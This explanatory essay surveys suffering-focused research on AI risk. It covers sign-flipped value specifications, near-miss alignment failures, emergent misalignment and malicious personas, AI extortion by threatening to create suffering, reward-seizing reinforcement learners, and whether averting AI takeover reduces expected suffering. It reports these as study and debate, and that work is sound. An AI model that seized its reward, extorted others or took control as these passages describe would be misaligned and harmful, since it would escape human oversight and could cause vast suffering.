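In the other example, which is simpler but more extreme, developers give an AI a perfect mathematical description of human values, V, and tell it to maximize V. An error flips the sign, so the AI maximizes −V and creates whatever humans consider worst. A more accurate description would make the result worse. Tomasik presented this as a toy example, and error-correcting memory or independent checks could make such a mistake much less likely.

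People sometimes make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, later said he had meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The mistake helped the hackers get into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

A sign flip would be far worse than the mistake about happy minds, because the AI would be trying to produce suffering. Tomasik used another made-up number to illustrate this, assuming that the future would otherwise contain a millionth as much suffering as it is possible to create. A sign flip would then cause a million times that amount, so if its probability were above one in a million, it would add more expected suffering than the future would otherwise contain. He called this calculation simplistic,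 and nobody knows the real probability.

Tomasik described the risk of near misses as a curve. The risk is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI with human values, peaks when developers know enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not enough to keep control of it, and falls to zero with perfect alignment. If humans keep control, they can notice that the AI's creatures are suffering and correct the mistake.

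The curve leaves out the other suffering an AI could cause, and Tomasik did not conclude that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might still know that people hate being eaten alive and avoid simulating it, whereas a paperclip maximizer would run such a simulation whenever it was useful. A near miss might also get sentience wrong and create far fewer sentient beings than humans would.

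Gloor includes some cases where the technology works as intended. An AI might obey controllers who hate some group of people or are too incompetent to foresee the results of their instructions. Developers might also finalize the AI's definition of suffering too early and leave out insect-like digital minds. An AI with a random goal would ignore those minds too, but one with human values is more likely to create them, perhaps in beautiful simulations of nature or in virtual-reality games. In another of Gloor's cases, a hostile AI threatens to create suffering unless an AI with human values gives up its resources.

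Learning values from history could also go wrong. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to views like this might put some other value above preventing pain.

Gloor expects the vast majority of flawed outcomes to involve no more suffering than ordinary misalignment. The main worry is rare extremes, which can still dominate the average. If 99 in 100 near misses were as bad as ordinary misalignment and the other was 1,000 times as bad, the average near miss would be about 11 times as bad. These numbers are illustrative, and there is no evidence for any particular figure.

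### How human would a failed AI be?

Near misses and random goals were easier to distinguish before large language models, which first learn by predicting human writing. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that this imitation gives the models vaguely human-like goals and that they don't behave like maximizers. The persona selection model, a similar theory from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, holds that an AI assistant's behaviour depends largely on a character the underlying model simulates.

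If that is right, a failed AI might resemble a badly flawed person more than a paperclip maximizer. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), of the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that character traits come in bundles because they occur together in human writing, so training that brings out one trait can bring out others. They point to experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. They would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent than sadistic or spiteful.

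This evidence would change Tomasik's lists. He included sadism only for humans, but an AI with a distorted human character might be sadistic too. It might also keep some human empathy, which would lower his figure of 80 for experiments. The training experiments show that a little training can give a model a range of bad traits, but they don't show which traits would matter most in an AI that controlled a civilization.

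Future AIs may also be less human-like. Developers now train models to solve problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, as well as to imitate text. The AI Frontiers commentary compares this with the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that often look alien to people, and suggests that this kind of training could make models' goals less human. Anthropic researchers raised a similar doubt about their own theory, because training after the imitation stage grew substantially in 2025 and they expected it to keep growing. If models lose their human traits, the older picture of an indifferent AI becomes more realistic again.

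### Conflict and extortion

An AI might also cause suffering deliberately because doing so would help it in a conflict. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have argued that some risks of deliberate harm are among the largest s-risks in expectation.

A misaligned AI could cause more suffering through extortion. If it didn't care about suffering, it could create, or threaten to create, large numbers of suffering minds to get resources from someone who does care. The target could be another AI from Earth or an alien civilization. There might be no suffering if the target gave in at once, but if it refused, the extortionist might carry out the threat so that others would believe the next one. Two paperclip maximizers would have no reason to threaten each other this way, because neither cares about suffering. The risk of extortion therefore makes a future with some compassionate AIs more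 dangerous than it first appears.

This also complicates attempts to make AI safer. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety test. If the fallback were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could gain power over it by creating suffering. They also describe AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal not to give an AI a complete description of human values. Without one, a sign flip could not direct the AI towards the outcomes humans consider worst, and an extortionist would have less to threaten it with.

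Gloor suggests that AIs expanding from different parts of the universe might also go to war over territory where they met, and that one of them might represent a civilization of happy beings. Competition could increase suffering even without war, because each AI would have to keep predicting its rivals and react quickly to them. Gloor thinks this may take more sentient processes than a single AI would need to run its factories undisturbed.

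War wastes resources, so capable AIs would have good reason to bargain, but they might fail to agree. For example, if two AIs each make a binding demand for 60% of a disputed territory before either can check what the other has done, their demands are incompatible and neither can back down. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes changing how AIs bargain so that every party ends up better off, whatever its original strategy. They might, for instance, agree in advance to make any conflict less destructive without changing who is likely to win. But DiGiovanni warns that AIs or the people overseeing them might rule out such agreements by making incompatible commitments first.

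## Is averting AI takeover good, bad or neutral on these views?

For someone who cares mainly about suffering, AI takeover is very different from a pandemic that kills everyone, because the AI would still be around and could colonize space. Writers on existential risk often treat takeover as one more way for humanity to go extinct.

### Extinction and takeover

If humanity dies out without a successor, aliens colonize the region with probability P, so expected suffering is P × S_alien. If humanity survives and colonizes space, expected suffering is S_human. But if a misaligned AI takes over and expands as far as humans would have, averting the takeover changes expected suffering from S_AI to S_human. P does not affect this comparison because colonists from Earth fill the region either way.

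Suppose, for illustration, that humans and aliens would each cause 100 units of suffering and a misaligned AI 200. If P is 70%, preventing extinction raises expected suffering from 70 to 100, and if P is 10%, from 10 to 100. Averting takeover lowers expected suffering from 200 to 100 in both cases. Evidence that aliens are common, such as Riché's estimate that they would recover 84% of the resources we left, therefore matters mainly for evaluating efforts to prevent extinction.

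The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* makes the same distinction but assumes, more hopefully, that aliens would probably share some human values, such as fun and learning. A biological disaster would leave space open to them, but a rogue AI would probably keep the region for itself, so the post favours putting more effort into AI risk. One commenter applied Finnveden's estimate that aliens would eventually take about 70% of the space we left. If aliens are as good as humans and the AI's expansion is no better than empty space, preventing extinction gains only the other 30% of the value and averting takeover gains all of it, so averting takeover is about three times as valuable.

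In Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, William MacAskill similarly distinguished human extinction from "total extinction", in which no intelligent life from Earth survives. He put the chance of passing the point of no return for total extinction this century at roughly 1–5%. On his definitions, most AI safety work tries to improve the future of intelligent life from Earth rather than to prevent total extinction.

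P matters again if the AI doesn't expand, or if it destroys itself after humans are gone. With the same illustrative numbers and P at 50%, a takeover would lead to 200 units of suffering if the AI expanded and only 50 if it left space open. If the AI expanded after fewer than a third of takeovers, the average would be below 100, and averting takeover would increase expected suffering. Expansion seems more likely than that, since extra resources help with almost any goal. But another commenter on the post about aliens thought nobody should be more than 90% confident about such details of a world after an AI catastrophe.

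In Tremlett's symposium, independent researcher Michael St Jules pointed out that our descendants, human or AI, could take resources aliens would have used, help the aliens, or get into a harmful conflict with them. The number of alien civilizations therefore affects S_AI and S_human as well as P. An indifferent AI might be more willing to start a war, while a compassionate civilization would be easier to extort, so it isn't clear which would cause more suffering if it met aliens.

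### What suffering-focused writers conclude

Gloor thinks preventing extinction from causes other than AI is an unpromising goal for downside-focused people, and possibly a harmful one, because it makes colonization more likely. Gloor is more favourable to AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals that people intend, because a compassionate superintelligence would prevent much of the suffering that an indifferent one would cause.

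Alignment work also risks producing near misses. Gloor therefore expected it to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if those doing it pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. Gloor was more confident about work on AI policy, because developing AI carefully and without an arms race looks good on almost any moral view.

Drawing on Tomasik's comparison, DiGiovanni instead found it plausible, "though very tentatively so", that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. On that estimate alone, averting takeover would be slightly bad.

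In his later guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni gave arguments on both sides. Alignment could prevent an AI from freely running computations that involve suffering or starting destructive conflicts, and it could give people time to decide how to settle space. But he also warned that alignment could help a malevolent ruler control a powerful AI, and that an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without preventing serious suffering. For these reasons, and because of the risk of near misses, he concluded that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, which is a weaker claim than saying it does harm on average.

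Tomasik leaves the question open. His made-up totals for the two futures were nearly equal, and in an early essay he had no strong opinion about which was worse. He thought the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, was at least not very negative in expectation.

In that essay, Tomasik also defended some work on preventing other catastrophes, because a civilization that had been through a nuclear war might be crueller when it colonized space. As an illustration, he assumed a 0.4% chance of a nuclear war that permanently stopped technological progress and a 16% chance of one that didn't. He valued colonization at −0.4 on average, so preventing the permanent halt had an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. He then assumed that colonization had a 20% chance of happening and that preventing the less severe kind of war would make the resulting future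 5% less bad. The expected benefit was 0.16 × 0.2 × 0.05, also 0.0016.

Tomasik admitted that he had rigged the numbers to balance, although he found them plausible. By this calculation, preventing war would do more harm than good if it made the future only 3% less bad. In a note added on 19 March 2013, he wrote that he had become less convinced by the essay and more worried that people working on extinction risk might be causing astronomical amounts of net suffering. In an essay last revised in July 2019, he advised people who want to reduce suffering to focus on making the future better if it happens, rather than on whether it happens.

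Participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* took up a similar choice in March 2025. The forum serves the effective altruism movement, and they debated whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. In the comments collected in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), suffering-focused participants generally favoured improving the future:

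- CanaanZhou, who believes that only reducing suffering matters in itself, argued for improving the quality of lives instead of prolonging our existence.
- JoA thought that reducing existential risk was likely to be harmful, because futures controlled by humans or by AI could both contain far more suffering than the present world. But JoA also doubted that anyone could reliably improve the distant future.
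- Kenneth Diao, who is sympathetic to a form of negative utilitarianism, doubted that the future would be as good as supporters of extinction-risk work assume, and pointed out that many rich and influential people already worry about extinction.
- St Jules saw no value in ensuring that future people exist for their own sake, but wanted their lives to go well if they did exist.

Another participant wrote of having "no idea" which option was better, and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective. The comments came from volunteers, so they don't show how common each view is. They are also weak evidence of views on takeover, because the organizers counted a future with intelligent AI successors as one where "we" survive. Someone could vote against extinction work and still want to stop a misaligned AI from taking control.

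### How many near misses would be too many?

To illustrate Gloor's worry about near misses, suppose that a future with successfully aligned AI contains 100 units of suffering, a takeover by an indifferent AI leads to 200, and a near miss leads to 2,000.

Suppose alignment work averts 19 takeovers, and 18 of them become successes while one becomes a near miss. The total suffering is 18 × 100 + 2,000 = 3,800 units, the same as 19 takeovers would have caused. On these numbers, averting takeovers reduces suffering only if fewer than 1 in 19 of them become near misses.

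In general, alignment work reduces suffering only if the share of near misses is below (S_AI − S_human)/(S_near miss − S_human), where S_human is the suffering in a successful future. If takeover caused 110 units instead of 200, the limit would fall to 1 in 190. If takeover caused no more suffering than success, as in Tomasik's totals, even alignment work that never led to a near miss would not reduce suffering. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities, so the example can't show whether alignment work is good or bad overall.

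The type of alignment work matters so much because, in this example, turning a near miss into a success saves 1,900 units, compared with 100 for turning a takeover into a success. A project that makes near misses less likely can be worth far more than one that only makes takeover less likely, even if near misses are rare. This is the main reason Gloor expects careful alignment work to be strongly positive.

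### Making failures less harmful

Gloor argued in 2016 that many things have to go right to reach a near-perfect future. The right people must build the first superintelligence, decide what values it should have, give it those values, and protect it against failures that are hard to foresee. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier, because it requires only some of these things. Gloor recommended "fail-safe" measures, which would make an AI cause less suffering if people lost control of it.

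Gloor suggested a fallback goal in case the main one fails, and also "dummy goals" for experiments by researchers who don't expect a sudden jump in ability. A dummy goal would be easy to program and interesting enough to test the AI's progress, but would lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. Getting developers to use one may be hard, because those who think such a jump very unlikely have little reason to prepare for it.

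Safety researchers could also focus on the kinds of AI whose failures would be worst. Gloor pointed to reinforcement learners that might seize control of their own reward signal and then, like the paperclip protector, have plenty of resources left for harmful research. Gloor warned that this work must not speed up AI development.

Another recommendation is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Gloor thought this would give people longer to notice a flaw before it became permanent. Gloor also favoured AI systems that act on what a human overseer would approve of after thinking for a very long time, rather than on the overseer's immediate reaction.

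Like Yudkowsky, Gloor thought that early AI designs should not try to specify human values in full. Developers might first build an AI with limited effects on the world that helps prevent arms races, giving everyone more time to think. But an AI able to restrain rival developers would need considerable influence, which its owners could misuse.

DiGiovanni thinks research on cooperation between AI systems is arguably more robust than alignment work. This research is meant to prevent the conflicts in which AIs might cause suffering deliberately, and it gets less attention than alignment.

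Work of this kind could help even if humans lose control. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a 2024 forum post, proposes making AI systems less "fussy", so that their preferences are easier to satisfy. An AI that gained little from each extra galaxy might have more reason to share territory and less to fight over it, which might reduce suffering from war. But it would also have more resources to spare, which might increase suffering from simulations.

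Recent work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) focuses on particular ways AI could cause extreme suffering, rather than on averting takeover in general. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on how language models acquire malicious personas, which CLR considers an especially worrying alignment failure. Its researchers led work on "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. They have also studied whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful.

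CLR's other main project is getting AIs to use safe Pareto improvements, the changes to bargaining that leave every party better off. For 2026, CLR staff planned to turn their draft policies into practical requests to AI companies and to hire one to three more researchers for the work on personas. They also planned to study how both projects could backfire and under what conditions acting on them would be safe. This caution is consistent with DiGiovanni's doubts, since even a project aimed directly at s-risks could increase them.

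### Why not try to bring about extinction?

The main authors firmly reject trying to make extinction more likely, even if colonization would probably increase suffering. Such an attempt could kill billions of people, and they give several reasons why it would be wrong or counterproductive even for someone who thought an empty universe would contain less suffering.

The first is that it would probably fail. Gloor's estimates of recovery imply that most large catastrophes would leave survivors who could eventually rebuild and colonize space, perhaps with worse values. DiGiovanni also warned that deliberately raising extinction risk could make other global catastrophes more likely. The attempt might therefore lead to a crueller civilization.

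It would also cause a backlash. Tomasik compared this to how Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo, and how critics associate opponents of technology with the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs. Most people already want to prevent suffering, but he feared that extreme tactics could make them hostile to anyone who made it a priority. For this reason, DiGiovanni considered even non-violent attempts to raise extinction risk counterproductive.

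Tomasik thought that resisting colonization outright had only a tiny chance of complete victory, while his proposed bargain with its supporters had a much better chance of preventing a substantial part of the suffering. The bargain would also be beneficial if colonization turned out to reduce suffering, which he thought was roughly 30% likely.

Both sides could start with small agreements. If one group plans to fund a campaign for space colonization and another a campaign against it, they could instead spend the money on a project they both support. Tomasik compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies never betrayed first but retaliated if the other player did. The comparison works only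 if both sides can see and respond to each other's choices, which may be hard for large movements with no leaders.

Gloor thinks this cooperation creates obligations on both sides. People who reduce extinction risk may be making vast suffering more likely, so some effort should go to preventing s-risks in return. Uncertainty about ethics supports a similar compromise. Someone who finds suffering-focused ethics plausible but isn't sure of it has good reason to avoid acts that would be catastrophic on other views and to look for projects that are good on most of them.

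Some critics object to the views themselves, arguing that any view on which extinction might be welcome must be wrong. Gloor granted that many people would rather change their moral position than accept this conclusion, but replied that giving high priority to suffering doesn't commit anyone to it. Someone who prioritizes suffering can also have duties to respect other people's goals, and most people want humanity to continue. Or they could judge the history of the world as a whole, and value a long history with great discoveries in addition to the welfare of individuals.

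That reply works only for people who value something besides reducing suffering. Someone who holds that only suffering matters must accept that painless extinction would be good if nothing worse followed. They can have strong reasons not to cause extinction, but their only reason to regret it would be the suffering involved.

Views that value happiness can also imply that a high risk of extinction is worth taking. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill imagined a flourishing society that stays within the solar system and lasts for billions of years. Someone who simply adds up happiness should trade that society for a gamble with a 10% chance of one 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction, because the gamble has twice the expected value. MacAskill found this hard to accept, but thought the alternatives had serious problems too.
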